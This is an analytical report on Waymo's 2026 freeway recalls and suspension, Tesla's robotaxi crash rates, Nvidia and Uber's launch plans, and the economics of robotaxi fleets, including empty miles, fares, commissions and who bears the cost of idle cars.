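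Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on city streets, but its worst trouble in 2026 was on freeways. In six incidents in Phoenix in April, its cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

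Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day and later recalled 3,871 cars. For a robotaxi, a recall usually means new software. The update was meant to help the cars recognise roadworks, treat them as more important than other freeway hazards, and slow down if they might be in a construction zone. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help. It had updated every driverless car by 29 June. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, though *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the service's return only at the end of July.

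The changes didn't solve the problem. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reported that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, a Waymo tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco. On 11 November, the California DMV called the company's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban will stay until Waymo shows the department that its corrections work.

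When Waymo then suspended its other freeway driving, it had been using freeways in five service areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On 19 November it filed a new recall over closed freeway lanes. It was still working on the remedy the next day (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*).

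Waymo says its cars hit nothing and nobody was hurt in the freeway incidents, so the crash rate gave no warning of the problem. A car that drives at speed past a road crew without hitting anyone adds miles to the record but no crash. If this happens often enough, a car will eventually hit someone, and only then would the danger appear in the crash rate.

Waymo filed another recall on the same day, after one of its cars followed a police officer's directions at a junction, briefly lost sight of the officer and then had a collision. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the fault as failing to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November.

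Waymo's fix for how its cars behave around school buses may also have failed. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In November 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation, covering nearly 3,000 cars, into whether the software update had worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the known violations happened after Waymo had installed the update. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are separately investigating a January crash in which a Waymo hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica.

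Waymo dealt with floods mostly by keeping its cars away from them. On 20 April an empty car detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in anyway. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the interim remedy as changes to the cars' maps and to the rules on the weather in which they may use faster roads. This is a sound precaution, but it makes the service less available and leaves the driving software to be fixed later.

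Apart from the flood, most of these failures involved temporary instructions, such as a row of cones, a bus's flashing lights or an officer's hand signals. Waymo's cars are very good at avoiding other traffic but have repeatedly failed to obey these instructions. Nvidia's software will face the same situations in California, and nobody outside the company knows how well it handles them.

### Tesla's robotaxi crashes

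Tesla's early crash numbers look bad. Electrek calculated that its robotaxis had nine crashes in about their first 500,000 miles, from July to November 2025. By February 2026 the total was 14 in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles, according to Fortune (2026). CarScoops notes that the cars crashed this often even with a safety operator in the front passenger seat.

Fortune compared this with one crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers, and concluded that Tesla's cars crashed about eight times as often. That exaggerates the difference, because one crash per 500,000 miles is close to the national rate that counts a collision between two cars only once. If every crashed vehicle is counted, human drivers would have had about 2.6 in 800,000 miles, and Tesla's 14 would be about five times as many. The human figure also leaves out crashes not reported to the police, while Tesla's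 list includes a car that hit an object in a car park, so the true difference is smaller still, by an unknown amount.

Tesla made the early reports harder to judge by having their written descriptions redacted as confidential. Readers could see that a car had collided with a cyclist in September 2025, but not who had turned in front of whom. Dan O'Dowd, whose Dawn Project campaigns against Tesla's software, accused the company of hiding its defects. More recent descriptions are public. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes a robotaxi in Dallas driving over a pothole at about 29 mph in September and a passenger reporting that they sought medical care. The report lists this as a minor injury with hospitalisation, which sounds worse than the description supports.

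The driverless record is more relevant to Tesla's plans. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a critical newsletter, lists 43 robotaxi crashes in NHTSA's data through September, 19 with a safety operator aboard and 24 without one. Tesla's driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles since January, so the 24 crashes amount to a little over 12 per million miles.

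Tesla's rate is about twice Waymo's rate in California in the third quarter, but only slightly above Waymo's rate there in the second. Tesla's figure is based on just 24 crashes, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 18 per million. The cities and reporting rules also differ. Tesla's cars probably crash more often than Waymo's currently do, but it's too early to say how much more.

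Motorhead's headline, that the robotaxis have become less safe than people, goes well beyond this evidence. Waymo estimates that human drivers in Austin have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, or six or seven over 2 million miles. Motorhead mentions only one injury crash among Tesla's 24 crashes. This is a good sign for Tesla, but with two more injury crashes, the result would be compatible with ordinary human driving. Tesla also hasn't published the data needed to compare its robotaxis with human drivers on the same streets.

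Tesla had much less data when it announced in July that it had completed 380,000 driverless miles without a notable incident. Live in the Future calculated that human drivers would average about one injury crash over that distance and have a 35% chance of none.

The Cybercab's crash record adds little evidence so far, because a crash rate can't be calculated without the number of miles driven. NHTSA had recorded eight Cybercab crashes by mid-November, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Four involved driverless cars and four involved test versions with a steering wheel, pedals and a human supervisor. In some of the crashes, the Cybercab was rear-ended in traffic or hit a pothole at 5 mph. But one was a collision with a passenger car at 53 mph, and Tesla listed the injuries as unknown.

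### Remote assistance and remote driving

Driverless cars still depend on remote human help. Waymo's cars in California stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in the third quarter, or about four times per 100 rides. Hubbard reports 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters, or about one every 200 miles. Waymo had roughly 2,100 cars in the state, so each needed help a little less than once a day on average.

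A low rate of remote assistance doesn't necessarily mean the cars are safer. The cars that drove between the cones in May would have done better to stop and ask for help, and Waymo's response included more remote assistance. A rising rate could mean that the software has become worse or more cautious. The steady rate mainly means that Waymo will need more remote help as its cars drive more miles, unless the software improves.

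Waymo's remote staff advise the car, but its software does the driving. Tesla's remote staff can also drive the car over a video link, as they do with stuck Cybercabs. Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote operator was driving a Tesla robotaxi, three of them since the driverless service began. In four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't continue by itself. More than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021 include no crash in which a remote operator was driving.

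Loynds notes that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but crash reports don't include takeovers that ended safely. Outsiders would need to know how often Tesla's staff drive remotely to judge whether it is dangerous, and Tesla hasn't published a figure. Tesla doesn't have to give the CPUC the kind of data that Waymo does, because it has no driverless service in California.

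Tesla reported that its automated system was engaged in all five crashes, and in two of them it didn't mark a remote operator as the driver. By July it had formally classified at least one crash as a remote-operator collision, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*. Clear labels matter because crashes caused by remote operators need different remedies from those caused by software.

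Uber and Nvidia have no remote assistance rate to report yet, because their service hasn't started.

### What Nvidia can show without a driverless record

Nvidia's safety evidence consists of simulation results, certificates for parts of its system, and the Halos framework. One advantage of this evidence over a crash record is that nobody has to be hurt to produce it.

Simulation is best for finding mistakes and testing fixes. Engineers could recreate the Burlingame closure in a simulator to learn whether new software handles that kind of roadworks. They wouldn't learn how often the car will meet something nobody thought to simulate, so they can't calculate a reliable crash rate for Los Angeles. Waymo has advanced simulators and far more driving experience than Nvidia, but its cars still drove into a closure four months after it updated them all.

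An inspector such as TÜV Rheinland can check whether Nvidia tested what it said it tested, whether the results support its claims, and whether the car responds properly when a computer fails. This can catch gaps that a company's own engineers miss. But the inspector judges the evidence that the car should be safe, and only driving can confirm that it is. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether to release software, then uses crash data to check whether the decision was right. By its launch date, Nvidia could have a good safety case but no driverless crash data.

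Launching with human operators will provide only some of the missing safety evidence. Operators can prevent crashes by taking over, so a clean record with operators doesn't show what the software would have done alone. Nvidia could simulate what would have happened without each takeover, but the results would again depend on how realistic the simulation was.

Waymo's California cars average about 170 miles a day. At that rate, 100 driverless cars running Nvidia's software would cover the 0.8 million miles in the injury row of the earlier table in about seven weeks. If they had no injury crash in that time, Nvidia would have its first real evidence that they injure people less often than human drivers do. To get similar evidence for serious injuries, the same 100 cars would have to run for more than two years without causing one.

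## What a ride costs, and who pays for the cars

Tesla is betting that the cheapest car will win, while Uber is betting that it can keep a fleet busier than anyone else. Waymo relies on enough riders opening its own app. All three approaches lower the cost of a ride, but by very different amounts.

### The cost of a passenger mile

A simple formula puts the three on the same scale:

cost per passenger mile = (vehicle cost per mile + running cost per mile) ÷ occupied share + commission

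A passenger mile is a mile driven with a rider aboard, whether that is one person or four. The vehicle cost per mile is the price of the car, with its sensors and computers, divided by the number of miles it lasts. Running costs include charging, cleaning, repairs, insurance, depots, remote assistance and any fee for the driving software. The occupied share is the fraction of the fleet's miles that are passenger miles. If it is 50%, the car drives two miles for every passenger mile, so both costs double per passenger mile. The commission is the part of the fare that a separate app keeps.

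No company publishes enough to fill in the formula, so most of the numbers below are assumptions, marked with an asterisk.

| | Waymo-type car | Cybercab | Nvidia-equipped car on Uber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $90,000* | $30,000 | $75,000* |
| Vehicle cost per mile, over 300,000 miles* | $0.30 | $0.10 | $0.25 |
| Running cost per mile | $0.60* | $0.60* | $0.65* |
| Occupied share | 52.1% | 52.1%* | 52.1%* |
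| Cost per passenger mile before commission | $1.73 | $1.34 | $1.73 |
| Commission, at 20% of the fare* | None | None | $0.43 |
| Total | $1.73 | $1.34 | $2.16 |

The table's price for a Waymo car is the $50,000 implied by the company's reported Hyundai deal plus a guess of $40,000 for the equipment. For the Cybercab, the table uses what Tesla charges customers, which may be more or less than the car costs to build. Uber and Nvidia haven't named their car, so the table uses $75,000, the middle of the range Khosrowshahi gave in August for the Lucid. An S-Class would be much more expensive, and at $150,000, also a guess, the cost before commission would be $2.21.

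The Nvidia car's running cost includes five cents a mile for software. Tesla's monthly fee for private owners comes to about six cents a mile if the car drives as many miles as a Waymo. Uber takes a commission if a fleet company owns the car. If Uber owns the car, there is no separate commission, but fares still have to cover the cost of its app.

These totals leave out interest, software development costs, and what Waymo and Tesla spend on their own apps. They are meant for comparing the three approaches, not forecasting profit.

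The Cybercab comes out cheapest because it costs $60,000 less than the Waymo-type car, which saves 20 cents a mile. Cheaper cars alone wouldn't close that gap for Waymo. Sacra's *Booking.com of robotaxi*, an investor research report, puts Waymo's target below $50,000 a vehicle. At $50,000, Waymo's cost would still be $1.47 a mile.

However, Tesla would lose its lead if its running costs were 20 cents a mile higher than Waymo's or if its occupied share fell to about 40%. A share that low is quite possible for a new service. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) found that Waymo's share was only 36% in its first month of full commercial service in California. At 36%, a Cybercab would cost $1.94 per passenger mile.

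Like Tesla, the Chinese company Baidu has a cheap robotaxi. Sacra puts its price at $28,000 to $30,000. Such a car would be hard to bring into the United States, but Tesla would have to compete with it elsewhere.

Before commission, Waymo and the Nvidia-equipped car happen to tie under these assumptions. With a 20% commission, a fleet company on Uber's app would need to carry passengers on 65% of its miles to match Waymo at 52%. A 10% commission would lower that to 58%. The ranking therefore depends more on empty miles and Uber's commission than on a few thousand dollars off the price of the car.

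### Nearly half of Waymo's California miles are empty

In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the second, Hubbard reports. The number of miles Waymo drove for each passenger mile therefore rose by 13%:

second quarter: 1 ÷ (1 − 0.411) ≈ 1.70

third quarter: 1 ÷ (1 − 0.479) ≈ 1.92

Under the table's assumptions, this raises the cost of a passenger mile from $1.53 to $1.73. Waymo would need cars about $31,000 cheaper to offset the increase. The real effect is probably somewhat smaller, because cleaning and customer support depend more on the number of rides than on miles.

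Waymo drove about 5.1 million more miles in the state in the third quarter than in the second, and roughly 4.4 million of those additional miles were empty. Its cars drove 3.9 empty miles per ride, up from 2.8.

The CPUC's data separate cars on their way to a pick-up from cars with no ride assigned. Miles with no ride assigned rose by 50% in one quarter, so longer drives to reach riders are probably not the main cause. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may instead have added cars faster than demand grew, sent cars to prepare new areas, or spread its fleet inefficiently while freeway service was only partly back.

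Having too many cars would be the most worrying explanation, and it fits the weak results in July and August. Preparation for new areas should be temporary, though Waymo received permission for its larger area only in mid-August, halfway through the quarter. These causes will also be hard to separate in the fourth-quarter figures, because Waymo stopped using freeways again in November.

The longer record suggests that growth alone won't solve Waymo's problem with empty miles. Abdelhalim analysed more than 86 million miles from August 2023 to December 2025 and found that passengers were aboard for about 54% of them. The share rose a lot at first, then stayed at 55% to 57% from mid-2025, although the service kept growing. Human drivers also drive empty for over 40% of their miles, according to an earlier estimate that Abdelhalim cites, so Waymo was about level with them until summer 2025.

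A robotaxi company can reduce empty miles by parking its cars between rides. But a parked car earns nothing, and it may become too old for service before it has driven 300,000 miles, so its owner also needs it to make many trips a day.

### How many rides each car provides

Waymo averaged about 24 rides per car per day in California in September, based on about 51,000 daily rides and at least 2,100 cars. That is close to an upper limit for the whole fleet, because 2,100 is a minimum. If California had 55% of the 4,488 cars in Waymo's November recall, the average would be just under 21. September was also a record month, and the same 2,100 cars would have averaged just under 20 in July and August. Cars in service give more rides than the fleet average, because some cars are always being repaired or tested.

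Slashdot quotes Bloomberg figures of roughly 4,000 cars and more than 500,000 trips a week nationwide, which works out to about 18 trips per car per day. The trip figure was already months old, so the real average is probably higher.

The California average also combines two very different markets. Sacra's *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu* estimates about 250,000 rides a week in San Francisco and 90,000 in Los Angeles. With Waymo's 1,200 cars in the Bay Area and 900 in Los Angeles, that is about 30 rides per car per day in the Bay Area and 14 in Los Angeles. These rates are rough because the ride estimates and car counts come from different months. But Uber's *Q4 2025 Earnings Autonomous Vehicles Spotlight* (2026) gives a similar ratio, with robotaxis in Los Angeles making about half as many trips a day as those in San Francisco.

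Los Angeles will be the harder launch city for Uber and Nvidia to make profitable, because people there live farther apart and travel farther. If Sacra's estimate is right, even Waymo's well-known service has trouble filling its cars there.

### Does Uber keep robotaxis busier?

Uber says it can get more trips out of each robotaxi than a company with its own app can. In the same February document, it estimated that Waymo's cars on Uber in Austin and Atlanta made about 30% more trips a day than the average robotaxi in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, where Waymo mainly uses its own app. It put their daily trips at more than twice the average for Los Angeles alone.

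Uber chose that comparison and had to estimate the other side from CPUC filings, outside reports and other companies' data. It did not publish trip counts for any of the five cities.

If cars in Los Angeles make half as many trips as those in San Francisco, as Uber claims, then its other claim, of twice the Los Angeles figure, means Uber kept Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta roughly as busy as, or a little busier than, the cars Waymo runs through its own app in San Francisco, its best market. The range Khosrowshahi gave in August, from the mid-20s to the low 30s, also fits the rough estimate of 30 for the Bay Area. This is still a good result for Uber, because San Francisco's short trips and dense demand are unusually favourable for robotaxis.

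But the size of the fleets could explain much of it. When Uber first promoted its results, in November 2025, Waymo had just over 100 cars in Austin and dozens in Atlanta, according to Molla's *Uber says it’s doing better in markets where it has autonomous vehicles*. An app with a whole city's riders can easily keep 100 cars busy by giving them the most convenient trips, while a company with 1,200 cars has to take less convenient ones as well.

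Uber replied in February that the trip rate had stayed stable as the fleets grew. By September 2026 Waymo had more than 300 cars in Austin and 200 in Atlanta, still far fewer than in the Bay Area. A fair test would compare the two apps in the same city with the same number of cars. Austin and Atlanta should allow a close version of this test in early 2028, while both apps offer Waymo's cars.

Even so, the swings in demand should give Uber some advantage. In Austin, demand on a typical Monday is about 45% of Saturday's, and at the quietest times it falls to only about 5% of the weekly peak.

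Waymo seems to have chosen to keep enough cars for the busiest times. It fulfilled 95.5% of ride requests in California in the last quarter of 2025, according to Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*. But that figure excludes people who open the app, see a long wait and leave without requesting a ride, so it can't be used to measure how much demand Waymo loses at busy times.

Uber's commission determines whether the extra trips are worth it to the car's owner. In the earlier invented example, each trip left $10 after its own costs, and the car cost $150 a day. With 24 trips a day through its own app, the owner makes $90 a day. Uber would increase the number of trips by 30%, to about 31 a day.

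| Arrangement | Trips a day | Owner's daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| Own app | 24 | $90 |
| Uber, 20% commission | 31.2 | $68 |
| Uber, 15% commission | 31.2 | $92 |
| Uber, 10% commission | 31.2 | $115 |

In this example, the owner gains from using Uber only if the commission is below about 15%. A small company would accept a higher commission, because it would have to spend heavily to get 24 trips a day through an unknown app. Waymo already has the riders, which helps explain why it is leaving even if Uber's figures are right.

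Uber hasn't published the share of miles that Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta drive with passengers. A car can make more trips and still drive as many empty miles per trip, so a busier fleet doesn't necessarily have a lower cost per mile.

### Fares and waiting times in the launch cities

Obi (2026), a company that compares ride prices, simulated 94,348 ride requests in the San Francisco Bay Area between 27 November 2025 and 1 January 2026, according to Particle.news' *Tesla Undercuts on Robotaxi Price as Waymo Closes Gap*. The newsletter The Rideshare Guy gives Lyft's average fare and Waymo's premium over both Lyft and Uber. Uber's and Waymo's average fares can be calculated from these figures.

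| Service | Average fare | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, with a person at the wheel | $8.17 | 15.3 minutes |
| Lyft | $15.47 | 5.1 minutes |
| Uber | About $17.50 | 3.2 minutes |
| Waymo | About $19.70 | 5.7 minutes |

Waymo charged about 13% more than Uber, and its riders waited almost twice as long. Many people were evidently willing to pay extra for a car without a driver. Waymo Premier members now get a 10% credit, which lowers a $19.70 ride to about $17.70, almost the same as Uber's fare, not counting the monthly fee.

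Tesla's fares are a poor guide to what a Cybercab ride will cost, because Tesla was still paying a person to sit in each car (Axios, *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times*, 2026). If that person earned $24 an hour and the car made two trips an hour, wages alone would come to $12 a trip, about $4 more than the fare. Tesla was probably using low prices to attract riders. It had only about 156 cars in the area, which explains the long waits.

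Uber estimated that robotaxi rides cost about 20% less than an equivalent UberX, its standard service, in Los Angeles, but at least 15% more in San Francisco. Waymo's cars in Los Angeles also make half as many trips as those in San Francisco, so if an UberX cost the same in both cities, each car in Los Angeles would bring in only about a third as much a day. Rides are longer in Los Angeles, which should narrow the gap.

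Uber and Nvidia could therefore charge the same as an ordinary Uber ride in San Francisco and still undercut Waymo. In Los Angeles, they would have to charge less than UberX just to match Waymo, and Uber would have to explain to its human drivers why a robotaxi ride costs less than theirs. But these fares are a year old. Uber has since cut its prices in both cities, and Waymo may have changed its own.

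Even Tesla's fare of $1.99 a kilometre, or $3.20 a mile, is well above the costs in the first table. Sacra estimates that a robotaxi costing less than $50,000 could return about 2.5 times its price each year. If an established fleet can earn that much, these companies' largest costs are developing the software and opening new cities, and fares could fall considerably once several companies compete.

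### Who has the riders

Waymo provided all of California's paid robotaxi rides in August, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*. Zoox's rides were free, and the state counts Tesla's as ordinary chauffeured rides. Most people, however, choose between a robotaxi and a human driver.

In San Francisco, Waymo has taken a substantial part of that wider market. *Waymo and Lyft now have the same market share in San Francisco* (Donnelly, 2025) reports the shares for trips within Waymo's service area. The June 2025 figure comes from the data company YipitData, as reported in The Star's *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US* (2025).

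| Date | Uber | Lyft | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 66% | 34% | Just starting |
| End of 2024 | 55% | 22% | About 22% |
| June 2025 | Still the largest | Below Waymo | 27% |

The first two rows exclude trips to the airport and to places Waymo doesn't serve, so they overstate Waymo's share of trips in the whole city. The last figure may cover a different area. Since then Waymo has added freeways and airports, then lost the freeways, and its growth has slowed. Neither company has published a comparable share for Los Angeles.

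Uber says the trend has turned. Khosrowshahi told analysts in August that Uber's "category position" in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix was higher than a year before, but he gave no percentages and didn't define the category. The recovery is impressive if he meant all ride-hailing, including Waymo, but if he meant only rides with human drivers, Uber could have taken the entire gain from Lyft.

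Studies of individual riders differ on whether Waymo takes trips from Uber. Earnest Analytics' *Waymo is officially taking share from Uber in 2025* found from card payments that Uber customers were spending 7.5% less on Uber a year after their first Waymo ride. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) found that Uber trips fell by 13.8% among riders who had started using Waymo and by 13.2% among Uber customers in the same markets who had never used it.

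The comparison group makes YipitData's study more informative. Established customers of any app tend to use it less over time, as some move away or buy a car, so if someone uses Uber less after their first Waymo ride, that doesn't prove Waymo caused it. But the study included only 268 Waymo riders, who had already used Uber much more than average. People who choose Waymo may also have been about to travel more anyway. The study weakens the claim that every Waymo ride is a lost Uber ride, but it can't show how many are.

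Waymo also keeps its customers longer. Earnest found that over 33% of them came back 13 quarters after their first ride, compared with 23% for Uber and 14% for Lyft. The earliest Waymo customers were probably enthusiasts, so later ones may be less loyal.

Trips within Uber's 20 largest American cities provide about 30% of its US ride bookings and 25% of the profits. Even if Waymo and Tesla won most of the riders in those cities, Uber would keep a large business in suburbs and small towns, where few robotaxis are likely to operate soon.

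### What competition does to human drivers

Uber needs those drivers for its busiest hours, so their pay affects the cost of its whole service. Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* uses data from drivers in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco over the two years to the second quarter of 2026. Gridwise warns that it can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in these markets.

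In San Francisco, the median fare stayed at $16.95, but Uber and Lyft's share of it fell from 19% to 10.2%. Drivers earned 16% more per quarter. The companies appear to have given up much of their income per trip to keep drivers, which suggests Uber couldn't easily charge a robotaxi partner 20% there either. With a 10% commission, the Nvidia-equipped car in the first table would cost $1.92 per passenger mile instead of $2.16.

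Drivers in Los Angeles have done worse. In October, *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reported, based on Gridwise data, that they had worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. The share of the fare that Uber and Lyft kept fell by only 3.3% in Los Angeles, compared with 46% in San Francisco, so Los Angeles drivers benefited much less from the drop.

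Drivers were finding fewer passengers, though some may also have chosen to work less. The Rideshare Guy's *Gridwise Data Shows AVs Starting to Bite Into Human Rideshare* reports that Los Angeles drivers completed nearly 10% fewer trips per hour at the end of 2025 than a year before. The fall was 5.3% across the five robotaxi cities and 2.6% nationwide, according to Gridwise (2026). Robotaxis might explain only the difference of 2.7 percentage points, and Los Angeles had other troubles in 2025, including protests that interrupted Waymo's service.

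*Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a drivers' union in Atlanta says Waymo's cars on Uber are lowering pay. Uber says that the number of drivers and their average hourly earnings rose in Austin and Atlanta in 2025. Uber's claim gets some support from figures from Solo, an app for gig workers, which The Rideshare Guy reports show hourly pay rising by about 1% in Atlanta in 2025 while it fell in 12 of 15 large American cities. But the figures include delivery workers, and a driver whose hourly pay rises slightly can still take home less if there are fewer hours of work.

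Uber and Lyft are also paying more to keep drivers on the road. In the five cities, bonuses and incentives rose from a total of 91 cents a trip to $1.61. If Uber adds its own robotaxis in Los Angeles, they will take more of the easy daytime trips from these drivers, and Uber may have to pay the drivers still more to work Friday nights.

### Who loses money when a car stands idle

When riders don't come, a robotaxi's owner is the first to lose money. Ownership arrangements differ so much that the same quiet week could cost Waymo a lot in one city and Uber very little.

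| Cars | Who pays when they stand idle |
|---|---|
| Waymo's cars, on its own app or Uber's | Waymo, and therefore mainly Alphabet |
| WeRide's and Avride's cars on Uber | The partner; Uber loses only its commission |
| Lucid cars with Nuro's software | Uber or the fleet company that buys them |
| Tesla's own robotaxis | Tesla |
| Cybercabs sold to the public | The private owner |
| Nvidia-equipped cars in the March plan | Not announced; probably Uber or a fleet company |

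Uber takes the least financial risk with Waymo, WeRide and Avride, a developer whose cars are on Uber's app in Dallas. In February, Fintool, an investor website, listed all three as owning their fleets. Uber takes on far more risk with Lucid. At $75,000 each, the 35,000 planned cars would cost about $2.6 billion. Spread over an assumed five years, that is about $525 million a year, or $41 per car per day, even if the cars are never used.

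Uber could afford that, but the loss would be noticeable. Its robotaxi business was not profitable in November 2025, Molla reported. Krishnamurthy told analysts in August that larger fleets would affect Uber's profits and that the company would give figures closer to the time. Uber's $10 billion pledge also covers depots, which it would have to keep paying for even if a partner owned the cars. This kind of burden worried Szumski at Morningstar.

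A fleet company that buys cars for Uber has fewer ways to recover. Uber can send riders to human drivers or to another company's robotaxis, but the fleet company depends on Uber for trips. Krishnamurthy gave no terms for the outside financing Uber is seeking, so it is not yet clear how much of the risk investors will accept or whether Uber will have to guarantee them a minimum income.

Idle cars are a smaller problem for Alphabet, at least for now. If all 4,488 cars in Waymo's last recall cost $90,000 each, the fleet cost about $400 million, a fortieth of the $16 billion Waymo raised in February. The outside investors in that round share the risk. This risk will grow when the 50,000 Hyundais arrive. They could cost $4.5 billion with equipment, and if Waymo buys fewer, it has no human drivers to cover the busy hours.

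Tesla can stop building Cybercabs if it has too many, although it would still have to pay for the factory. It could also sell the surplus. A private buyer would pay about $26 a day over five years for the car and its software, and can't yet earn fares to cover that. If Tesla opens its network to private cars, it could earn money from each trip while thousands of owners pay for the cars that stand idle. But owners would soon notice if Tesla sent the best trips to its own fleet.

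### How Nvidia gets paid

Nvidia risks the least if robotaxis run empty, because it sells computers to carmakers before the cars carry passengers. It may also charge for the driving software, but neither Uber nor Nvidia has published those terms. Their March announcements gave no price, and Khosrowshahi mentioned the launch in August without saying what Uber would pay. In February, before the full plan, Fintool listed the partnership only as a data arrangement, with no investment or vehicles.

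The form of Nvidia's fee matters as much as the amount. A single licence fee of $15,000 per car would equal five cents a mile if the car lasted 300,000 miles. If the service failed after 50,000 miles, the owner would have paid 30 cents a mile. At a fee of five cents a mile, Nvidia would receive only $2,500 and would share the loss. It could also take a percentage of each fare, which would give it a direct interest in keeping the cars full.

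With a fee based on miles, Nvidia would earn as much from an empty car as from a full one. At an occupied share of 52%, almost half of its income from the fee would come from miles that no rider paid for. Uber would do better to pay per ride or per passenger mile, particularly in Los Angeles, where the cars are likely to be hardest to fill.
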